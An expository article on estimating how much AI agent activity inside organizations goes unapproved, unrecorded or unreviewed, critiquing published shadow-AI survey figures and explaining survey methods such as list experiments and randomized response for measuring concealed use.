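# Estimating how much AI agent activity inside organizations escapes oversight

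## What it means for AI agent activity to escape oversight

An AI agent is software in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) works in a loop, choosing actions that tools carry out. An agent reconciling last month's invoices might open the accounting database, compare entries, correct one and email a supplier, with no human involvement between steps. Employees and software suppliers often bring agents into an organization faster than anyone lists them, and many listed agents work without anyone reading their logs. Security teams that want to forecast incidents and regulators who want to write rules need an estimate of this unseen activity so they can account for it.

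The estimate depends heavily on what counts as escaping oversight. Organizational oversight means approval, recording or review by someone in the organization other than the agent's user. An agent can have any one of these without the others, but published figures combine them so often that readers can rarely tell which is missing.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on office laptops, contrasts this with an agent, which acts. To run an agent, a program sends a model a task, and the model replies with a proposed action, such as running a command. The program extracts the action from the reply, has a tool execute it, then feeds the result back to the model and prompts it again. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, small programs that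 use a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, to give an agent access to a tool or data source.

A product's name is a poor guide to which of the two someone is using. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, points out that a single chat window can range from answering questions to acting on websites by itself, so users may not foresee when a request will have real consequences.

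Researchers also differ on what counts as an agent. The Index includes only publicly available products that have write access to a computer and can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only that an AI system have tools that let it take actions. A home-made script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands is an agent by Anthropic's definition and by Canale and Soulis's, but could never appear in the Index. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes agents that merely execute predefined workflows from those that act independently. Under the definition above, automation is not an agent when a programmer fixed every step in advance, even if one step calls a language model. Survey respondents may well be less strict, in which case their counts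 of "agents" include some ordinary automation.

### How agents get in

In the most familiar case, an employee installs an agent. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run on a laptop with all the privileges of the person who started them. Employees can also write their own agents. Canale and Soulis note that a working agent fits in a few dozen lines of code, with no installer or product name, so an inventory of installed software will not list it.

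Suppliers also bring in agents by switching on new features in software the organization approved long ago. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Several managers described AI features appearing this way without a new assessment. Finally, organizations deploy agents officially. On six of the 30 products in the Index, once someone has set up an agent, it can start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and finish without human involvement.

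The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Unknown agents had most often emerged in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), language-model platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-created workflows (40%). Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are a better guide to the range of places where unknown agents emerge than to their exact ranking. Canale and Soulis add that agents may themselves write and schedule scripts, some of which call a model, but say they know of no measurement of how often this happens.

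### Four questions that published figures merge

**Has the organization approved the agent?** Shadow IT is technology that people use for work without the approval of their organization's IT department. Similarly, shadow AI is AI tools, including chatbots and agents, that people use for work without their organization's approval. Approval is not always clear-cut. One of the Australian managers described staff using approved technology, on data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. An agent that a supplier has switched on inside an approved product is a similar case, and anyone making an estimate has to state whether they count it as approved.

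An unapproved agent may still show up in the network log every day, so lack of approval does not settle whether an agent appears in any record. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies, distinguishes systems that business units run covertly from systems they run openly, in alignment with the IT department, and uses the term "shadow IT" only for the covert kind. A definition based on lack of approval alone is wider, because it also covers unapproved agents that appear in records.

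**Does a person or an automated monitor examine what the agent does?** A log that nobody reads will not prevent an accident, though it may help investigators afterward. Of the 30 products in the Index, 12 provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit.

Users differ in how closely they check their agents' steps. A user might approve each command before it runs, watch the screen, or leave the agent running unattended.

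A report by the security vendor Reco shows how these questions get mixed up. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) states that 80% of AI tools operate with no oversight. According to *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026), only 20% of the AI tools that Reco observed at 62 large enterprises had IT or security approval, so the 80% refers to tools without approval. Since Reco took its data from its own monitoring platform, every tool in the count had left a trace somewhere, and the figure doesn't show how many of them anyone reviewed.

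Another example comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. Based on a survey of 750 technology executives, it announced that 47% of agents are "not actively monitored and not secured". Monitoring and security are different, and the combined figure doesn't show how many agents lack only one of them. Gravitee also puts the total at 3 million agents and the ungoverned ones at more than 1.5 million, but 47% of 3 million is about 1.4 million, so the figure is no more precise than "about half".

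### Why the user's own checking is a separate matter

An agent can escape oversight even when its user is attentive. The user wants the task done and, if using the agent was a bad idea, is usually the person who misjudged it. The user's checks also may leave no record for a colleague to read. In the Australian interviews, managers described unapproved AI use as almost entirely conversational, with a human involved throughout. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues still concluded that organizations might be unable to reconstruct what data went in or how an output was produced.

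Checking by users does affect the risk, however. If users catch half of the harmful actions before they take effect, the expected damage falls by roughly half, even if nobody else in the organization knows the agent exists. Two organizations with the same oversight gap can therefore face quite different levels of risk.

The best data on how much users check their agents come from Anthropic's study of its own customers. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared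 to have a human involved in some way. This figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. When one agent hands a job to another, the first agent is the user, so any checking by the user is done by software. An agent that starts work when an email arrives may have no one watching it, even though the organization approved the agent.

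### The hidden, unreviewed and unwatched shares

Take all the actions that agents in an organization perform over some period, and call their number *N*. Let *H* be the number of actions by agents that appear in no inventory or record the organization ordinarily keeps, and let *U* be the number of actions that are on record but that no person or automated monitor ever examines. Then:

- hidden share = *H* / *N*
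- unreviewed share = *U* / *N*
- unwatched share = (*H* + *U*) / *N*

No action falls under both *H* and *U*, so the two can be added. If an agent is listed in an inventory but its actions aren't logged, those actions belong in *U*, because the organization knows the agent is there and could start monitoring it. If a reviewer reads one of every twenty logged actions, the other nineteen also belong in *U*.

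The word "ordinarily" excludes special searches. Suppose a company hires a consultant to scan every laptop for unlisted agents and finds thirty. Those thirty count as hidden for the period before the scan. If special searches counted as records, agents would drop out of the hidden share as soon as they were found, and the share could never be measured. If the company later starts running the scan every week, the scan becomes an ordinary record and the hidden share does fall.

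A record also counts only if the organization keeps it. Anthropic can see the tool calls that agents request through its service, but that does not help an employer who never receives the data. Likewise, the traces an agent leaves on a laptop do not count until somebody collects them.

### An invented example

Ten agents at an imaginary company take 1,000 actions in a week.

| Agents | Actions | Approved | On record | Reviewed | Counts as |
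|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | yes | yes | yes | watched |
| 2 | 300 | yes | yes | no | unreviewed |
| 1 | 40 | no | yes | yes | watched |
| 3 | 60 | no | no | no | hidden |

Four of the ten agents lack approval, so a survey could accurately report that 40% of the company's agents are unapproved. Those four take only 100 of the 1,000 actions, and 40 of the 100 are recorded and reviewed. The other 60 make the hidden share 6%. The unreviewed share is 30%, all from approved agents, which brings the unwatched share to 36%. A manager who responded to the 40% figure by searching for shadow AI would address only a sixth of the unwatched activity.

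The hidden share of actions can also be larger than the unapproved share of agents. If the three hidden agents are coding agents that work through the night and take 6,000 actions instead of 60, 40% of the agents are still unapproved, but the hidden share of actions is now 6,000 out of 6,940, or 86%.

### What to count

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's run as a path of steps, each a call to the language model, a use of a tool or a delegation to another agent. The tool call is the natural unit for estimating unseen activity because it is where the agent reads or changes something outside the model. Anthropic also counted tool calls, but warned that long coding sessions with hundreds of file edits count for far more than an agent that does its job in two steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in its sample. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared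 to be irreversible, so a share of actions measures activity, and estimating risk from it requires judgment about which actions matter.

Most published figures use other units. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that 82% of organizations discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, which is compatible with almost any share of agents being hidden. If 100 companies each ran 100 agents and 82 of the companies had overlooked one agent each, the figure would still be 82%, but fewer than 1% of the agents would be unknown.

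The share of people who use unapproved AI tools is also a poor measure of how much activity escapes oversight. In Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey of professionals, 34% admitted to using AI tools that their organization had not approved, but some of them may do so hourly and others twice a year. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, cites platform data from the security vendor LayerX in which slightly more than 40% of employees used AI at least once a quarter but only about 20% used it weekly. The share of tools that escape oversight has the same weakness. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, Reco's count included browser extensions and MCP servers. An extension that someone tried once therefore counts as much as an agent that runs all day.

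Another problem is that most of the evidence on shadow AI is about chatbots rather than agents. Fortune (2025) reported a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for their daily tasks. This is again a share of companies. Thomson Reuters defines shadow AI to include both chatbots and coding assistants. One question in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* asks what information people have shared with "an AI tool" such as ChatGPT "or AI agent" such as Microsoft Copilot, so the answers do not distinguish tools from agents.

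Where researchers did ask about the two separately, managers at 26 of the 27 Australian operators said that shadow AI was common, but none reported any shadow agents. This doesn't show that there were none. The interviewees were mostly senior, and one said that staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents without management knowing until they wanted to share them. An agent whose builder never wanted to share it would not have come up. Agent use was also changing rapidly when the interviews ended in April 2026. Anthropic notes in a later report on Claude Code that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to apply figures for unapproved chatbot use to agents.

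## What employees and managers report in surveys

The most direct way to find out about unapproved AI use is to ask people in the organization. Employees know which tools they use but may not admit to using unapproved ones. Managers and security staff have less to hide, but they know only about the use they have noticed. Most published figures come from one of these two groups, and press accounts sometimes present managers' answers as employees' own.

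### What employees say about their own use

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped pay for it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They recruited people from online panels and matched most national samples to the population by age, gender and region.

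Employees who used AI at work answered the question "At your work, how often have you…" for each behavior in a list. When asked how often they had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines, 56% answered never, 13% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often. The widely quoted 44% combines the last two groups, so it includes people who broke a rule once. When asked how often they had avoided revealing their use of AI, 19% answered rarely and 42% sometimes or more often, which gives the 61% that is also widely quoted.

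Both percentages leave out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. With them included, the share of employees who have broken an AI rule falls from 44% to about 32%, and the share who do so at least sometimes falls from 31% to about 23%.

Even the lower figures don't measure shadow AI, because someone who pastes customer records into the company's own chatbot may well be breaking a rule with an approved tool. But people can only report breaking rules they know about. Only two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, almost one in five didn't know whether it had one, and 56% of AI users had used a tool without knowing whether this was allowed. The 61% who had avoided revealing AI use is an even poorer measure of the hidden share, since it would count an employee who doesn't mention that the company's licensed assistant drafted a memo, even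 though the assistant's logs may contain the whole exchange.

Breaches such as uploading company data to public AI tools were most common among employees who said their organization had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective, but employers may also impose bans where staff already use AI heavily, or heavy users may be more likely to notice a ban. In any of these cases, a ban is not enough reason to estimate a company's unseen activity at zero.

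In December 2025 and January 2026, the computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries about AI, all at organizations with at least 1,000 staff. The headline of its press release, *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled, Driving Hidden Risk*, contradicts the text, which says that more than 70% of employees use AI weekly and "up to one third" of them operate beyond IT oversight. The headline seems to apply the figure for weekly use to uncontrolled use. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* more carefully reports that between a fifth and a third of workers use AI outside the IT department's influence and governance.

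The release, which also advertises a Lenovo security service, doesn't include the survey question. Its wording matters because employees often can't tell what IT can see. A person who opens a private chatbot account on a company laptop may believe that nobody knows, while the company's network log records every visit.

The highest percentage comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), which surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of the employees with access to company AI, 88% also used personal AI tools for business tasks. This may include some approved use, since some employers allow personal tools, and the percentage doesn't cover employees whose company provides no AI.

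In Australia, the reported rate of personal AI tool use depends heavily on which group is counted. Gartner (2026) surveyed 574 people there and found that 86% of those whose employers expected them to use AI used personal tools. That group was 38% of the sample, or about 220 people, so the personal-tool users in it made up at most 33% of all the Australians surveyed.

The table converts the four results to a common base.

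| Survey | Published figure | Group it describes | Rough share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 44% have broken AI rules | employees who use AI at work | 32% |
| Lenovo | a fifth to a third use AI outside IT's control | employees of large organizations | 20–33% |
| Gartner, 40 countries | 88% also use personal AI | employees with company AI | at least 44% |
| Gartner, Australia | 86% also use personal AI | employees whose employers expect them to use AI | at least 28–33% |

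The third row uses Gartner's statement that most employees are offered company AI and takes "most" to mean at least half. The last row gives a range because the release doesn't make clear whether the 86% refers to everyone whose employer expects AI use or only to those who also receive company tools. Both Gartner rows are minimums because they leave out personal use by everyone else.

Three of the four rows include a figure near one third, and Thomson Reuters found that 34% of professionals use unapproved tools. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surveys asked about four different things: rule-breaking, IT control, personal tools and approval. Together, they suggest that between a fifth and a half of employees have used AI at work in a way that their employer had not arranged. None of these figures shows how often they did so.

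### What managers say about agents

Respondents to surveys that mention agents tend to be people in charge. For AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research surveyed 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programs. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned the study. All the respondents worked in healthcare, finance or government, in roughly equal numbers, so the results don't describe companies in general.

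The survey found that 21.1% of respondents didn't know whether people were using unsanctioned tools to create AI agents. Osterman Research (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes this as 21.1% of organizations being "unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity". That description is broader than the survey result. It would also cover a manager who knows that staff have built agents with an unsanctioned tool but doesn't know what the agents do, and the 21.1% doesn't include such managers.

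The other 79% do not necessarily know. About three quarters of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could detect shadow agents, but another result from the same survey is a reason to discount such confidence. Among those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorized access to data, 72% had experienced an AI-related case of it in the past year.

The corresponding "don't know" figure for generative AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. AvePoint presents the rise as a loss of visibility. That may be right, but managers may instead see as much as before and be more aware of what they are missing.

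AvePoint also reports that 46.9% of employees rely on agents daily or weekly, but this figure is an average of what the 750 respondents estimated about their own workforces. In IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*, AvePoint's chief executive presents it as a fact about "nearly half of global employees". The respondents' estimate for generative AI assistants was almost the same, at 49.6%. The more likely explanation is that many respondents didn't distinguish agents from assistants, in which case the survey contains little information about agents. It is also possible that employees in these organizations use agents about as often as chatbots.

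### Where "29% of employees" comes from

The Microsoft news headline "Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work" is based on a figure of 29%, which has become one of the most repeated statistics on shadow agents.

The figure that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents appears in Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report on AI security, which attributes it to a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. Microsoft commissioned the survey from Hypothesis Group, a research agency. Microsoft's blog post about the report, *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, gives the percentage in the main text but mentions the survey only in a footnote. Two trade press articles then presented the figure as employees' own answers, although the survey did not put the question to ordinary employees. DQ India's *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags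 behind* has 29% of employees "admitting" to using unsanctioned agents, and Digital Today's *Microsoft report warns of double-agent risks as AI agents spread* reports that 29% of employees "said" they had used them.

A footnote in *Cyber Pulse* gives the source as Microsoft's Data Security Index, published as *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026). According to the Index, Hypothesis Group surveyed 1,725 people online between July 16 and August 11, 2025. They were chief information security officers and other senior decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees, excluding education, government and non-profits. But the 29% figure is not in the Index, and neither the Index, *Cyber Pulse* nor the blog post gives the wording of the question that produced it.

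Other results in the Index suggest what the question may have been. It reports, "among surveyed data security decision-makers", that 58% of employees use personal credentials to access generative AI for work and that 57% use personal devices. Each respondent probably estimated a percentage for their own company, and Hypothesis Group averaged the answers. The 29% could be an average of this kind too, or it could be the share of respondents who said that someone in their company had used an unsanctioned agent. In that second case, the figure would have the same weakness as the Cloud Security Alliance's 82% of organizations, and the true share of employees might be below 1%.

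Suppose the figure is an average of estimates. Security leaders can report reliably on what their policies say, which tools they block, what their monitoring has flagged and how many incidents they have handled. They can also report their own worries, and 38% of those in the Index were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or oversight. It is much harder for them to estimate how many employees use unsanctioned agents, because they would need to know how many their monitoring missed.

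In a company of 1,000 people, suppose 50 use unsanctioned agents and the security team's tools have detected 10 of them. The head of security has evidence that 1% of employees use such agents. To reach the correct figure of 5%, they would have to assume that the tools miss four users out of five, which they could not learn from the logs. Some security heads in this position will answer 1%, others will add a margin, and others will repeat a number from a vendor's report. Averaging 1,725 such answers cancels out individual quirks but not errors that most respondents share. It also gives a company of 500 people the same weight as one of 50,000, unless the researchers correct for size.

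The 29% is therefore reasonable evidence that security leaders in mid-2025 believed unsanctioned agents were already in use. It has almost no value as a measurement of employees' behavior, so it should not go into a calculation of the hidden share, even as a rough starting point.

### Twenty-seven operators and no shadow agents

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions to establish whether a manager is talking about a chatbot or an agent. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 people at the 27 Australian operators for 45 to 60 minutes each. All but one of the operators reported shadow AI, which one manager put at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The remaining operator attributed its lack of shadow AI to blocking unapproved tools early. None of the operators reported a shadow agent.

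The reported absence of shadow agents is credible for several reasons. These businesses are tightly regulated and adopt new technology slowly. Some had turned off risky features in the AI products they allowed, including agent functions. The managers also knew that their staff used unapproved chatbots and talked freely about it, and one had used shadow AI to prepare a technical report.

But their wording was less definite than the result suggests. One manager said "I don't believe we have any shadow agentic AI", and another said of agent platforms that "we're not seeing any of that at all". These statements describe what the managers believed and had observed, so how much they prove depends on how likely the managers were to notice a shadow agent if there was one.

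As a rough calculation, let *p* be the share of operators that have at least one shadow agent, and *q* the probability that the person interviewed at such an operator knows about it and says so. If the operators are independent, the probability that none of the 27 reports a shadow agent is (1 − *pq*)^27. Suppose half of the operators have one. If *q* is one half, the chance that none of the 27 reports one is about 1 in 2,400, so the interviews would be strong evidence against *p* being that high. If *q* is one tenth, the chance is 25%, and the interviews would be only weak evidence.

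Several details in the study point to a low *q*. Only one of the 32 participants worked mainly in security and risk. The monitoring they described was largely designed to catch visits to public AI services and uploads of sensitive data, which wouldn't necessarily show whether a person or a program made the request. Participants also said that administrators "can install anything" and had deployed tools without seeking approval, and that developers installed tools or started models before asking. These are the employees best able to run an agent, and in this study formal review most easily missed them. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports reflect only what an organization can see of itself, and that their focus on senior staff may under-represent local practices.

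It therefore seems unlikely that shadow agents were both common and conspicuous at these operators. The interviews are equally consistent with there being none and with a few running unnoticed on technical staff's laptops. The result would also need adjustment before being applied to other industries. A software company has many more people who could set up a coding agent in an afternoon, and probably fewer rules against doing so.

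### Does the gap between workers and firms reveal secret use?

Because managers don't always know how much AI their workers use, another argument compares surveys of workers with surveys of firms. In the United States, surveys of workers found that about 35–40% used AI on the job, while the main survey of firms found that only 5–7% of businesses used it. The gap might seem to be AI use that employers don't know about.

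The economist Alexander Bick and four co-authors conclude in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) that most of the gap is an artifact of measurement. From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose marketing department wrote every advertisement with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The equivalent survey in the European Union asks about all business purposes. Among the firms there that use AI, about 21% use it in production and 35% use it in marketing and sales.

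In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question to ask whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%, because firms were already using AI in ways the old question left out.

A large difference remains. Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. Applying the European pattern to the 7% measured with the old American question in early 2025 predicts a rate of 34%, twice the 17% measured with the new question. Applying it to the 10% measured in October 2025 predicts 45%.

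Bick and his co-authors doubt that firm size explains the shortfall. The European survey leaves out businesses with fewer than 10 employees, but leaving them out of the American survey makes little difference. They think the format of the question may matter more. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and a list may remind people of uses they wouldn't think of when asked a single general question. Two supplements to the American survey that asked more detailed questions found higher adoption. It is still unknown how much of the shortfall the format explains, and the European pattern may not hold in the United States.

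Secret use probably lowers the American figure somewhat, since the person filling in the form can't report use they don't know about. But European managers can't report it either, and the prediction comes from their answers. Secret use would explain the rest of the shortfall only if American workers hid AI from their employers considerably more than European workers do, and the St. Louis Fed analysis offers no evidence of that.

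Even with perfect questions, the two surveys would also be hard to compare because one counts workers and the other counts firms. For example, an economy might have one company of 910 people, where 40% of staff openly use AI, and nine shops of 10 people each, where no one does. A survey of firms would show 10% adoption, and a survey of workers would show 36%. That gap is almost as wide as the one that puzzled researchers, even though no one in the example is hiding their AI use.

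A sound test would ask workers and their own employers matching questions, then count the cases in which a worker reports using a tool that the employer believes is not in use. Until someone does this on a large scale, the difference between the two national percentages can't be used to estimate hidden AI use.

### What the surveys leave open about agents

For chatbots, the surveys and interviews agree that unapproved use is common in most organizations and continues after employers provide their own tools. In the Melbourne study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, compared with 42% who used tools from their employer. The Australian managers said that approved tools had reduced shadow use but not ended it. These findings come from different countries and kinds of respondents, and sponsors with something to sell paid for only some of them.

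No comparable survey data exists for agents. The Melbourne questionnaire covered the types of AI tools people used but had no category for agents. The closest option, selected by 18% of AI users, was a category of special-purpose tools that included both workflow automation and predictive analytics. The fieldwork also ended almost two years ago. Gartner's and Lenovo's headline figures cover AI tools in general, and the figures from Microsoft and AvePoint are managers' reports about other people.

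The chatbot figures can't be scaled down to estimate unapproved agent activity, because that would require knowing what fraction of people who use unapproved chatbots also run unapproved agents, and how many actions those agents take. Unapproved chatbot use could stay flat while agent activity grew tenfold.

A better survey would describe the behavior and avoid the word "agent", which respondents understand in different ways. It could ask whether, in the past seven days, AI software had changed files, run commands or sent messages for respondents without their approving each step. It could then ask on how many days this happened, on whose device and account, and whether anyone else at work could see a record of it. The last question would capture only what respondents believe, but it would distinguish lack of approval from lack of a record.

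Even this survey would miss some of the activity. Employees can't report an agent they don't know about, such as one that a supplier has switched on inside a product they use. Those who run their own agents rarely know how many actions the agents take. People who have broken a rule also have a reason not to say so. Although the Melbourne survey was anonymous, Gillespie and colleagues warned that their figures might be too low. Among AI users, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. We would expect this gap if some respondents were more candid about their colleagues than about themselves, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied, because many people can witness or hear about the same colleague.

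## Asking about AI use that people may want to hide

People underreport many things besides AI use. Survey researchers call the tendency to give the more respectable answer social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared survey answers with independent evidence of what the same respondents had done. In one extreme case, 85% of the Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. Some people misreport because they fear punishment, others because they fear what people will think, and others because they don't want to admit the behavior even to themselves.

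Employees have reason to fear disclosing that they use AI. They can be disciplined if they broke a rule, and they can lose respect even if the use was permitted. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 US knowledge workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. About three in four workers in the same research were open about their AI use with managers and peers, but that figure is self-reported.

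Employees may overstate rather than understate their AI use when their employer wants them to use it, as the economist Alex Imas acknowledges in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). The same employee might exaggerate their use of the company's licensed agent and not mention another agent they use on a private account.

Researchers have three main ways to measure AI use that people may want to hide: asking about colleagues, list experiments and randomized response. Each relies on an assumption that may not hold in a workplace.

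### Questions about colleagues

People who won't admit to a behavior may readily say that others do it. Ling, Kale and Imas (*Underreporting of AI use*, 2026) asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90% for their peers. The most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about others was four to five days.

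If respondents are typical of the student body and know what their peers do, the two figures should agree. The survey shows only that the amount by which students understate their own use and the amount by which they overstate their peers' use add up to about 30 percentage points. The true share could be 90% if every student is right about their peers and many lie about themselves, or 60% if everyone is honest and many are mistaken about their peers.

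To find out which was more likely, the researchers asked 98 other undergraduates to explain the gap. The students mostly cited shame and the fear of seeming lazy or unable to do the work, and Ling, Kale and Imas concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap. Imas told Chicago Booth Review that the truth was probably close to 90%, but acknowledged that nobody had checked students' actual use. The explanations are also students' guesses about other students, so they could be wrong in the same way as the estimates of peers' use. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* quotes one student who thought a small group of visible users made everyone else assume most people used AI. It also notes that students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

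The wording of the question may have widened the gap. According to KQED's account, 90% of students believed that "the average student on campus" uses AI. If 60% of students use it, an informed respondent could agree with that statement, because most students do. The 90% would then be the share of respondents who regard AI use as normal, not an estimate of the share of students who use it. Asking how many of ten named classmates use AI would avoid this problem.

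Asking employees about their colleagues' use of agents at work could overestimate that use, because ten people may all report the one enthusiast who talks about agents at lunch. It could also miss use that colleagues don't see, so a developer whose agent runs overnight on a laptop at home may go unreported.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last Friday" and "I have changed teams since January". The other group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one, for example "I have used an AI agent that my employer hasn't approved". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. The estimate is:

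share with the sensitive behavior = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

If the means are 1.62 and 1.50, the estimate is 12%. Nobody can tell from a count of 2 whether the sensitive statement was one of the two.

*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used the method in an online survey, names three assumptions: researchers assign people to the groups at random, adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and nobody lies about the sensitive statement. People also lose their anonymity if every statement applies to them, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person.

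This anonymity makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.040, so the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points either way. If the researchers had asked the same 2,000 people directly and 30% had said yes, the margin would have been about 2 points. A list experiment would need about 31,000 respondents to match that precision. This example is fairly typical. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, cite an estimate that list experiments are about 14 times noisier than direct questions.

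An 8-point margin of error may be tolerable when estimating chatbot use, since a large share of staff use chatbots. But if 3% of employees run unapproved agents, a list experiment of this size can't distinguish that rate from zero.

The best-known list experiments on AI concern students. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) surveyed 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT, while the list experiment put the share at 23.7%. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) found a similar gap among British undergraduates in August 2024, with 8.9% when asked directly and 21.9% from the list experiment.

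Newton's gap is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. The standard error of the list estimate was 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 35% and nearly reaches the direct figure. The direct question also let students answer "I used them but I don't know if it was cheating", which 9.4% chose, while the list had no such option. If students with the same doubts counted the cheating statement as true in the list, they would account for most of the gap without having hidden anything. Employees who don't know whether a tool is approved would cause the same problem in a workplace survey.

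There appears to be no published list experiment on AI use among ordinary employees. One of the nearest studies, *Academics and Generative AI* (2025), put indirect questions to 214 university teachers, but it didn't include a list experiment, and all of the teachers already used AI for work. The student results can't substitute for data on employees, who face different rules and penalties and often have managers who encourage AI.

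### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965. Each respondent draws a card that reads "I have used an unapproved agent" with probability *p* and "I have not used an unapproved agent" otherwise. The respondent answers "true" or "false" without showing anyone the card, so a "true" reveals little about any one person.

Because the researcher knows *p*, the answers still reveal the share for the whole group. Let π be the share of people who have used an unapproved agent and λ the share who answer "true". People answer "true" if they have used one and draw the first statement, or if they haven't and draw the second:

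λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

Solving for π gives Warner's formula:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.7 and λ = 0.42, π = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30, so 30% have used an unapproved agent. With 2,000 respondents, the 95% margin is about 5 points, wider than for a direct question but narrower than for the list in the example above. Moving *p* closer to 1 makes the estimate more precise but protects respondents less, and at *p* = 0.5 the answers contain no information about π.

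The method assumes that people follow the card. If one person in ten distrusts the procedure and says "false" regardless of the card, λ falls from 0.42 to about 0.38 and the estimate falls from 30% to 19.5%. Careless answers raise the estimate when the behavior is rare. If 3% of employees use unapproved agents and one respondent in ten answers at random, the estimate is almost 8%, most of which comes from the random answers.

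### How the indirect methods perform against the truth

Indirect methods usually produce higher estimates of embarrassing behavior than direct questions do, and researchers often treat the higher figure as more accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that confusion can also raise an estimate, so only independent evidence about the same individuals can show which method is more accurate. They found only two studies that had checked list experiments this way, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 18% of the reports of tax evasion in the list experiment were false, compared with 5% for direct questions. In a study of voter turnout, many respondents seem to have entered a plausible number without counting the items that applied to them.

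Newton saw this kind of confusion in a pilot. The survey included an attention check with six statements, of which only the fifth, "I am a living human being", could be true. Students should have answered 1, the number of true statements, but many answered 5, the position of the true statement. Newton then reworded the instructions and added an example.

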